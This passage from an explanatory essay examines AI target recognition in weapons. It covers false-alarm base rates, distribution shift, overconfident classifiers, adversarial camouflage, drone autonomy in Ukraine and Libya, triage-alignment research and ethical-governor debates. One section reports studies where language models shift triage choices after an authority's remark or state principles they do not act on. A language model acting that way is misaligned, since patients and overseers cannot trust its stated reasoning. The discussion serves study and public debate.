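The formula also needs the true probability p, which depends on how common targets are where the weapon is searching. Suppose a program raises an alarm for 95 per cent of military objects (its sensitivity) and wrongly raises one for 2 per cent of everything else. If it scans 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military, it will raise on average 19 true alarms and 19.6 false ones (2 per cent of the other 980 objects), so about 49 per cent of its alarms will be right. If only 2 of the 1,000 objects are military, the share falls to about 9 per cent.

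| Military objects among 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 2 | 99.8% |
| 20 | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |

The program is identical in all three rows. Its alarms are almost always right over an armoured column and usually wrong over a suburb, so the commander's choice of where to send it strongly affects how many civilians it endangers. If 20 of 1,000 objects are military, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for 95 per cent of alarms to be correct. If only 2 are military, they would have to cut it to 0.01 per cent, or one false alarm in 10,000 harmless objects.

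A threshold on the score does not solve this by itself. Suppose the engineers trained the model on equal numbers of military and civilian objects, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.95 then means the odds that an object is military are 19 to 1. But on a road where those odds are 20 to 980 before the model scores the object, a score of 0.95 raises them only to 19 × 20/980, or about 0.39 to 1, a probability of 28 per cent. A weapon that fired on objects with that score would be wrong almost three times in four. Engineers can correct the scores if they know how common targets are, but in a war they have to guess, and the proportion may differ from one village to the next.

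The example also gives a reason to distrust any single accuracy figure. A program that never raised an alarm would be 98 per cent accurate, because it would classify 980 of the 1,000 objects correctly.

### When conditions change

Engineers distinguish several kinds of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and has to work at night. In a label shift, the classes look the same but become more or less common, as in the table above. In a concept shift, the input stays the same but its correct label changes.

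Radar images provide a clear test of the first kind. For decades researchers have tested their methods on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles, and scores are high. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports an average accuracy of about 96 per cent, although the best version of its model still confused two types of Soviet-designed armoured vehicle. The paper also warns that the result may not carry over to new data.

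*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) gives a good reason for that warning. The researchers blanked out the vehicle in the middle of each MSTAR picture, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A network still named the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, about seven times the rate of guessing. Presumably each type had stood on its own patch of ground when the radar recorded it. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with more types of vehicle, the network was right 63.3 per cent of the time, or 25 times the rate of guessing. With only the vehicle visible, accuracy was 98.5 per cent on MSTAR and 87.3 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, so the networks did not need the background, but nothing in their training discouraged them from using it. The policy that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin used a similar shortcut.

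The researchers then tested a network on scenes that were not in its training data. Its accuracy on ATRNet-STAR fell to 22.8 per cent. Removing the background raised this to 30.8 per cent, close to the best published result for that kind of image, 33.6 per cent. The misleading background therefore explains part of the drop, but most of it remains when the images show only the vehicle.

Concept shift is harder to fix, because a better camera or network doesn't help. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time and then went back to carrying civilians. The bus looks the same in both uses. In March 2026, Air Force Times reported a real case of outdated status, after a cruise missile killed at least 168 people at a school in Minab, Iran. The building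 had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Former military officials blamed outdated data supplied by people, not a recognition model, but a model trained on the old labels would have reproduced the same mistake.

### High confidence in a wrong answer

A model is well calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that it is right in 90 per cent of the cases it scores at 0.9. Engineers can check this on held-back examples and adjust scores that are too high, but the adjustment may fail under distribution shift.

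The best-known military failure of calibration became public in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks about it by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force. An experimental program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile, using data from a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. It then had to find several missiles using data from a second sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

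This is one general's spoken summary. It doesn't give the number of trials or explain what counted as a correct answer, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Air Force Times has since written that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson described a test with a second sensor. If his figures are roughly right, though, they show how badly a firing threshold can fail. A threshold of 0.9 implies that a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target. If the true probability of a target is 0.25, the expected harm is 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 from firing and 0.25 from holding fire. The weapon would therefore fire even though, by its designers' own weighting, firing is 27 times worse than holding fire.

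Newer work finds the same problem in other sensors. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested a learned radar detector as the clutter (unwanted echoes from the sea surface) changed. The detector could remain highly confident in wrong answers, and its average confidence no longer indicated its accuracy. The paper proposes comparing the full distribution of the detector's outputs in the field with the mixture of classes in its training data, which gave better estimates of the error rate without labels for the new data. A crew could use such an estimate to decide when to switch a system off, but it covers errors over many cases and cannot show whether the next alarm is wrong.

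More data is the usual remedy, but it is harder to get than in civilian work. A maker of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from every angle, but few people can do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles, according to Defense One. Developers therefore generate artificial training pictures from the real ones they have. Ukraine's drones, by contrast, record terabytes of video a day, but developers there told Euromaidan Press that sorting and labelling it is among the most expensive parts of their work.

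### Deliberate deception

Armies have long hidden their vehicles and built dummies. They can also compute a pattern that lowers the score a learned model gives a vehicle, sometimes while leaving the vehicle visible to people.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) tested such patterns in a limited physical experiment. The researchers projected camouflaged vehicles onto small 3D-printed scenes and photographed them with a phone. The detector missed every vehicle, but the researchers took too few pictures to report the usual measure of accuracy, and a laboratory projection is very different from paint on a muddy lorry. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts its patterns to the colours of ordinary camouflage, which would make them easier to print on cloth, but the paper explicitly makes no claim that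 they would hide anything in the field.

Cruder methods are already in use. After Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, the Russians repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that this was meant to make the aircraft look less like the image stored in a drone. She did not say whether it had worked. Both sides also set out inflatable tanks and fake guns. In the example with 20 military objects among 1,000, adding 20 decoys that the system classifies as tanks would cut the share of correct alarms from 49 to 32 per cent.

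CSIS claims in its key findings that the software counters decoys and camouflage that would fool a person, but later lists both among the most pressing obstacles to target recognition. The people who use the software mostly support the second statement. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for the Ukrainian front, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed tanks that good pilots could see, even though it had been trained on a lot of footage of Russian tanks in fields.

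### What appearance does not reveal

A tank is a military objective wherever it stands, but a person's status depends on what they are doing, what they intend and what has just happened to them. A soldier lying still beside a trench may be waiting to shoot, or he may be too badly wounded to fight, in which case the law protects him. If a soldier in each condition produces the same picture, any system that computes a fixed score from the picture will score them the same. More training can bring that score closer to the share of such soldiers who are still fighting, but the score still can't distinguish one from the other.

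Video helps a system recognise surrender, because dropping a rifle and raising both hands are visible acts. But the system has to recognise them in smoke, at dusk, from above and in a few pixels, and surrenders are rare in training data compared with vehicles on roads. There is also no standard way to surrender. This matters in practice because many soldiers at the front now see no enemy except drones. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who had not seen any Ukrainian soldiers until he gave himself up.

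Civilian status is also hard to determine, because a farmer may carry a rifle, a fighter may wear a tracksuit, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it wants states to ban autonomous weapons that attack people. It sees much less risk in attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because these are unlikely to become civilian between launch and strike.

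Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a recognition program that flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons its users could not have predicted. If a human has to act on the flag, he can look at the video, see that there is no weapon and do nothing, provided he does not simply accept the label. With an autonomous weapon, nobody may be able to catch the error. They add that even a correct label does not settle whether to attack, because there may be reasons to spare a soldier who is a lawful target. They contend that people grasp such reasons by trained judgement, and that nobody could write them all down or train a system on each. They assert more than they prove that no future system could learn this kind of judgement, but the claim is hardly in dispute for a small model on a drone's processor, which returns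 a class and a score.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most of the weapons using machine learning that reporters have seen in Ukraine avoid these difficulties because a person chooses the target. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack near the village of Borysivka with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Russian jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones. The pilot and navigator found the target building, checked it against a map and locked the drone onto it. The drone lost contact with them during its dive, continued by itself and hit an outside wall. It is unclear whether the strike harmed anyone.

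Soldiers call this function target lock or pixel lock. The pilot places a cursor over an object, and the software follows that part of the picture and steers towards it. The software does not need to classify the object as, for example, a tank or a school bus. Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, works this way, and a reporter watched it repeatedly pursue a moving car with nobody at the controls. Conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds and no other traffic. According to The New York Times, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units by the end of 2025.

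Early versions could take over for the last 400 metres, and by the summer of 2025 the limit had risen to 2,000 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, this means the system can control the flight for 72 seconds instead of 14. If the link is down during that time, nobody can call off the attack, even if someone walks into view.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The figures come from interviews with people who buy, use or sell the technology, and no independent trial supports them, but an improvement is believable because jamming brings down so many ordinary drones. The figures measure how often a drone reaches the target its pilot chose. They don't show how often the pilot chose correctly, or how well software would choose in the pilot's place.

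Other products do recognise classes of target. The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its software on open-source pictures to identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and says it detects and locks on to them from a kilometre away. X-Drone, also Ukrainian, has trained software to search for a stationary target such as an oil tank and hit it without a pilot. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 per cent certainty, and that the next version would match the best pilots. On his screen, vehicles in the background had lower percentages than those in front. The percentages are the model's own scores, and Simpson's program also had high scores. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, firing at 80 per cent would be justified only if a wrongful strike were no worse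 than four missed targets.

Claims about Russian weapons come largely from Ukrainians who have examined the wreckage. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's defence forces, told the BBC in 2025 that one captured drone could find and attack targets by itself and neither sent nor received signals. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of November 2026, states that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock on automatically and continue after losing contact. It relies on reports from Ukrainian intelligence for weapons that search for and choose their own targets. An examiner can establish from the hardware that a drone has no radio link, but it is much harder to establish what the drone would have attacked, because that depends on its software and on the instructions for that flight.

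According to the same investigation, an error rate of 25 per cent would not matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. Accepting that rate amounts to setting a firing threshold, because a force that accepts one wrong strike in four acts as if a wrongful strike were no worse than three missed targets. If the force counts only the price of the drone, it gives no weight to harm to civilians.

Accounts differ on whether anyone has achieved full autonomy. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that a battlefield dominated by such drones has not arrived but is plausible within a few years. An analyst in Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems says in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, from August 2026, that all the systems at the front still largely have a human in the loop.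 But a National Guard drone developer told Euromaidan Press that both sides already have the capability and seldom use it. Some of the disagreement is over definitions, because those who deny that fully autonomous weapons exist usually mean a single drone that navigates, searches, selects and strikes by itself with a camera. Harpy has long done the equivalent against radars. An analyst in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an intermediate arrangement, in which an operator guides the drone to an area and the drone looks for its target there after losing the link.

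### The Kargu-2 in Libya

People often cite a 2020 attack in Libya as the first time an autonomous weapon hunted people. The account comes from a March 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts, and ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage. The Tripoli government's forces, supported by Turkey, were driving back Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

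The headlines went further than the wording supports. The "or" leaves unclear which weapon attacked whom, "remotely engaged" could also describe a drone with a pilot, and "programmed to" describes a capability without establishing that anyone used it that day. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone.

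The manufacturer's statements do not settle the matter either. STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, advertised the drone as having autonomous and manual modes, "machine learning" and "real-time image processing" (KPBS, 2021). After the UN report appeared, STM denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Each statement served the company's interests at the time. Even a confirmed autonomous attack would not show whether the drone had recognised people or vehicles, or had flown to a position that someone entered beforehand. The logs might show which happened, but no outside party has published them.

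### Would a machine make fewer mistakes than a soldier?

Defenders of these weapons argue that they should be compared with people, who also kill the wrong targets. Lawfare lists a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another US strike in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification. Soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes angry. *Warfare* quotes a Pentagon official, Gordon Johnson, who predicted in 2005 that robots would do a better job because they feel neither hunger nor fear and do not care if the man next to them has just been shot. A machine could also record every shot, while up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines in research cited by *Warfare* would not report a comrade for harming an innocent person.

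The firing formula strengthens this argument. A soldier who holds his fire may die if the figure in the doorway turns out to be hostile, so C_miss is high for him. If a drone waits, its owner risks only the drone. If this halves C_miss, a wrongful strike weighs as much as 40 missed targets instead of 20, and the threshold rises from 0.952 to 0.976. The drone should then hold its fire in doubtful cases where a soldier would shoot. However, remote control already provides much of this benefit, because a pilot who flies a drone by radio from a cellar is also removed from the danger in the doorway. Autonomy adds to the benefit mainly where the radio link fails.

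The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* argues that makers of new weapons have often promised more precise and humane war, yet civilians have fared no better in today's most technologically advanced conflicts. This is a fair response to manufacturers' marketing, but it is weaker evidence about target recognition, because people aim the weapons that cause most of the destruction in these wars.

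There are few direct comparisons between people and software, and the available ones favour people. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that the US targeting platform Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Software has improved since, and some of the newest models may do much better. The accuracy figures also do not separate false alarms from misses, and the analysts were not under fire, unlike the soldiers in Johnson's argument.

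A test that could settle the question would give soldiers and software the same pictures, time to decide and information about the area. It would include camouflage, decoys, bad weather, people who are wounded or surrendering, and places that were absent from the training data. The testers would report wrongful strikes and missed targets separately, and state how common real targets were, so that readers could decide how to weigh the two kinds of error. They would also have to test soldiers who use the software, because most armies now work that way.

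Records from actual war, including the number of attacks, would still be necessary. According to CSIS, self-guiding drones need one or two attempts per target, compared with eight or nine for ordinary drones, and a soldier can learn to use them in a day or less. This ease of use may lead to more strikes. If soldiers make 100 strikes and 5 per cent hit the wrong people, there are five wrongful strikes. Machines that get only 2 per cent wrong but make 1,000 strikes would produce 20.

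## How a machine decides whom to save

Armed forces also use automatic systems to protect people. Such a system may choose which incoming rocket to intercept or which casualty to treat first, take the controls from a pilot, or call off a strike. It works much like a weapon with a firing threshold. The software estimates the result of each action and ranks the results by an objective that people chose beforehand.

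### One interceptor and three rockets

Suppose three rockets are coming and the defenders have one interceptor left, which succeeds with probability 0.9. The first rocket would kill an average of five civilians in a village, and the second would kill an average of eight soldiers in a barracks. The third would destroy an unmanned radar, which would kill nobody that day but lead to ten more soldiers' deaths in later raids. The expected number of lives saved by firing at a rocket is 0.9 times the number of deaths it would cause, and that number depends on which deaths the objective counts.

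| Deaths the objective counts | Village | Barracks | Radar | Interceptor defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | Village |
| Immediate | 4.5 | 7.2 | 0 | Barracks |
| All | 4.5 | 7.2 | 9 | Radar |

The rockets, forecasts and interceptor are the same in every row, so the objective determines who lives, and better sensors could not show which row is right.

A defence ministry might prefer a mixture. It could count one civilian as w soldiers and a later death as a fraction d of an immediate one, perhaps because a crew may repair the radar before the next raid. The rockets aimed at the village, the barracks and the radar then have weights of 5w, 8 and 10d, leaving out the factor of 0.9 that applies to all three. The interceptor defends the village only if w is above both 1.6 and 2d. If w is 1, it defends the radar when d is above 0.8 and the barracks when d is below 0.8. An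 engineer who then lowers d from 0.85 to 0.75 to allow for faster repairs switches the defence from the radar to the barracks, possibly without having thought about the barracks.

With reinforcement learning, engineers can make the choice without noticing. Suppose they want to minimise all deaths, but their simulator ends each round when the last rocket lands. Deaths in later raids then never affect the reward, so training does not reward the policy for preserving the radar for those raids.

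### Taking the controls from a pilot

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, makes a much easier choice and needs no machine learning. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration and survived because the system pulled his aircraft up.

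The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin were among the system's developers, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. An older count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Both counts come from organisations that helped build the system, and each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, though there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious. The laboratory also states that 75 per cent of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The saves alone cannot confirm the developer's 98 per cent figure.

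Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override it. Engineers could write the rule by hand because hills do not move and are not disguised. The objective is also easy to agree on, because saving the pilot does not kill anyone else.

### Triage and the missing answer key

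Triage is deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can treat at once. In March 2022 DARPA launched In the Moment, a research programme on whether software could make these decisions in a way that soldiers would trust. The programme was to last three and a half years (DARPA, 2022). Its first phase dealt with small units in remote places and its second with mass casualties (DARPA, 2023). The second phase began in April 2025, as the contractor Kitware reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

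The programme studies difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, and does not aim to train software to perform a task competently (DARPA, 2025). Because these decisions have no agreed answer, researchers cannot score the software by counting correct answers. They give trusted people a set of dilemmas, record how their choices vary, and then see where the software's choices on the same dilemmas fall in that range, according to a DARPA statement in Defence Connect's *DARPA assesses algorithmic decision-making for defence operations*.

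In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe four attributes on which people differ. Merit focus is how much someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, and affiliation focus is how much someone favours patients from their own unit. The other two are how much medics protect themselves and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have. In a simplified version of the method, a medic who favours the patient from his own unit in seven out of ten dilemmas would get an affiliation score of 0.7. A program that does so in six of the ten would match him better than a program that does so in only one.

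The software is built around language models. In the approach Kitware describes in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, a model scores each option against the chosen attributes. Researchers have also steered models with instructions in plain English. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) gives a model a paragraph that either tells it to ignore personal relationships and social status or allows it to break rules that it believes lead to a worse outcome. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses six attributes, each set high or low. A demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025) sets a triage program to high "moral desert", which favours patients according to what they deserve. The three objectives in the interceptor example were formulas. Here a paragraph of text replaces the formula, and its effect depends on how a learned model responds to the wording.

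McVay and colleagues tested the approach with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by software that matched those attributes, software that did not match them and unadjusted software. Participants trusted software more when its choices were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so agreement accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The effect was clearer when participants had to say which program they would hand decisions to. They picked the matched program over the unadjusted one 85 per cent of the time.

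These results measure agreement and trust, and don't show that more patients would live. A medic who wrongly favours his own unit will agree with software that does the same. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat the wounded, so software set to high affiliation focus or high merit focus could easily break the law while matching its user perfectly. The researchers do not recommend these settings, and it is useful to know that medics differ in this way. But someone still has to decide which human preferences a machine may copy, even if its alignment score is high.

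A separate DARPA competition, the Triage Challenge, is about assessing injuries, a task that usually has a correct answer. Even so, *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), which describes a system tested in the competition's field trials, proposes that such software support expert responders rather than replace them.

### Testing language models with dilemmas

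If a paragraph of instructions can change whom a language model treats first, a passing remark may too. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tests this on models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, the model must choose whether to first treat 7 patients who arrive by private ambulance from a residential community or 15 who walk over from a bus terminal. The descriptions hint at the patients' wealth but don't mention their injuries. The researchers then add a sentence saying that the chief of emergency medicine would prefer to start with the 7 patients or, in another version, with the 15.

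Both versions of the chief's remark are necessary. Suppose a model picks the 15 patients in 80 per cent of trials without the remark, and in 50 per cent when the chief prefers the other 7. The model might defer to any authority, or it might favour wealthy patients when the remark provides a justification. Reversing the remark, so that the chief prefers the 15, helps to separate these explanations. The difference would matter a great deal in an army, where the remark might come from a superior officer.

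Models may also state one principle and act on another. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites earlier studies that found this. It examines three stages of a model's healthcare decision: whether patients are responsible for their behaviour, whether that behaviour caused their disease, and who gets the care. A model could agree with most people at the first stage and still disagree with them at the last, so asking about its principles doesn't reliably show how it will allocate care.

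Human answers are also an awkward standard. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which tests language models on trolley problems, lists millions of human votes on the same questions. About 73 per cent of voters said they would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but only 38 per cent would do so if they were that one person. The voters risked nothing by answering, and the second figure may reflect self-preservation more than a judgement about what is right. Software that copied the majority would sacrifice a stranger to save five people but would not sacrifice its user to do so.

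### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to build restraint into the weapon itself. His "ethical governor" is a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. He took the name from the device that kept steam engines running at a safe speed.

The governor relies on hand-written rules. Its prohibitions come from the law of war and the mission orders, and its obligations, such as engaging enemy convoys, come from the orders. The governor allows an attack only if the recognition software identifies the target with enough confidence, no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It then searches for the combination of weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. A table sets how much harm is acceptable given the target's importance.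 If no combination meets these requirements, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

Arkin's prototype ran in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the zone where it was free to attack, and the governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the strike because the targets had an importance of 2 on a scale of 5, and the table permitted low civilian harm at that level. At an importance of 1, the table permitted none, and the governor would have blocked the bomb. Arkin made up the numbers for the demonstration, but for a real weapon an official would have to set them, and so decide whether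 people like those in the taxi may die.

Arkin proposes the governor as part of a wider argument that robots could behave more ethically in war than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he sees a robot's lack of fear and anger as an advantage, as Gordon Johnson did at the Pentagon. A robot may also have better sensors and combine information faster than a soldier. He adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

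Arkin supports his case with a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, published in 2006. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely to mistreat people. The survey is good evidence that soldiers often fall short, but it does not show that a robot would do better. A robot feels no anger, but it also lacks the reluctance to kill that has saved people. Software can also be as overconfident as a crew under stress, as the Air Force's missile-finding program was.

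Arkin does not claim that robots would be perfect, and he lists recognizing civilians reliably among the unsolved problems. He told Hyman, a technology journalist, that he did not know whether the Defense Department intended to use his design.

### Objections to error

Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics, argues in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that the governor has no sensors of its own and leaves the hard part, recognising objects, to software that others have yet to develop. If that software labels an ambulance as an armoured carrier, the governor won't apply its rule against attacking ambulances.

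Sharkey also separates an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon that does the least damage. A program might find a bomb that kills 50 children at a school instead of 200. The hard problem is whether to attack at all, given what the strike would achieve and how the local population would react. Arkin's table answers the hard problem only because people have already decided how important the target is. Sharkey quotes an Air Force pilot who asks how software could reproduce gut instinct. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov relied on such judgement with much more at stake when he dismissed a false missile warning in 1983.

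Machine learning has weakened another of Sharkey's arguments. He wrote that a computer needs a definition of "civilian" precise enough to turn into code, and that the law does not supply one. A system can instead learn from labelled examples, though these help only where the difference between civilians and combatants is visible. Sharkey also thought that even limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years, but little more than a decade later companies in Ukraine were selling software that recognises types of vehicle.

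Sharkey objects even to calling a robot "humane". He imagines a care-home owner who lets the residents freeze to save money until a court makes him install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because people made the moral decision. Arkin could accept this and claim instead that people might kill fewer civilians if they used such machines. This wording does help to keep responsibility with people. Sharkey fears that it would otherwise be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer was to blame.

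In *Robots and Respect*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes more to Arkin, accepting that machines may distinguish targets reliably in restricted settings such as submarine warfare, and might even do so better than people. But he doubts that rules can capture ethics. He also rejects Arkin's proposal that an operator monitor the robot's reasoning and step in when necessary, because this would give up the speed and independence from radio links that make autonomy attractive. Others have proposed that the robot refer difficult cases to a person, but a machine that can't judge ethical questions reliably can't be trusted to recognise which ones are difficult.

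Arkin and Sparrow disagree most sharply about the standard a machine has to meet. Arkin compares robots with actual soldiers. Sparrow replies that deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants cannot be excused because others kill three. Soldiers can choose to obey the law, so we may demand that they do, whereas a commander who sends an unreliable machine knows that it will make some wrongful attacks. This is a fair point about blame, but the civilian who would be the third to die still has a strong interest in which force the commander sends. Sparrow rejects the argument that civilians would consent to the less deadly option, replying that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either.

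### Objections to a machine deciding at all

Better technology could in principle answer most of these objections, but not a second kind, which the Red Cross describes as "independent of technological capability" (quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, 2018). Someone who would forbid even a weapon that never attacks anyone the law protects has this second kind of objection, because they object to a machine making the decision at all.

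The usual reason is human dignity. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who argue that programming a robot to kill a human treats a rational being as "merely an object". Sparrow develops a related idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that an attacker must treat even an enemy in war as a person, which requires a relationship between the two. If a robot chooses the target, nobody seems to have decided whether that person should live or die.

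Sparrow acknowledges a difficulty with this argument. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually does not know who is there, yet few people think that this alone makes the attack wrong. If a robot is only the officer's tool, the officer's relationship to the people it kills is no more distant. Sparrow therefore appeals to social convention instead. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead no pain, but it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for the dead person's humanity. Sparrow believes that most people see killing by robot in the same way, and that this is enough to justify a ban. He concedes that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics might like, since conventions can change.

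His argument also depends on the public opposing killer robots on principle. People who tell a pollster that they dislike the robots may simply expect them to make mistakes, so *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, asked separately whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. It does not show how many of those who object on principle would change their minds if machines were shown to kill fewer civilians.

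Defenders of autonomous weapons have several replies. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that a precise weapon that kills at once might violate dignity less than one that leaves people to die slowly. The philosopher Jack Madock argues that objections based on a machine's lack of reasons, respect or responsibility must be wrong, because they would forbid even a war fought with autonomous weapons in which nobody died. This argument counts against a ban on all uses of such weapons, but someone who objects only to machines killing people can agree that such a war is permissible. Against the claim that machines would be more humane, *Crimes of dispassion* argues that systematic killing by machine encourages the people around the machines to devalue their targets and weakens those people's own moral agency, which would be harmful even if the weapons never missed.

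The dignity objection has less force when a machine protects people. Nobody would rather leave the last interceptor unfired than let software aim it, and the enemy, not the software, kills anyone left undefended. The objection also has less force against a governor that can only block attacks. If a pilot chooses every target and the software can block the shot when it recognises a red cross on a roof, no machine selects anyone to die, and some of Arkin's benefits remain. Mistakes would still lead to deaths, because a false alarm could let a rocket launcher escape, and an enemy who learned of the rule could paint red crosses on his launchers.

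## How human supervisors lose the decision

A pilot who chooses every target still makes the decision, even if software can block his shot. Most targeting software reverses these roles by proposing targets and letting a person block the strike. That person may approve every strike and still have little influence on who dies, because they have too little time, too many proposals to review, or nothing on the screen to check a proposal against.

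Governments have a political reason to keep the approval step even when it achieves little. In all nine countries surveyed for *Beyond Killer Robots*, fully autonomous lethal force had the least public support of six military uses of AI. The paper also warns that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice".

### What "meaningful human control" means

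The control a supervisor should have is usually called meaningful human control. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016) confirms that Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, coined the phrase. The group's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. States in the CCW later took up wording on human judgement and control.

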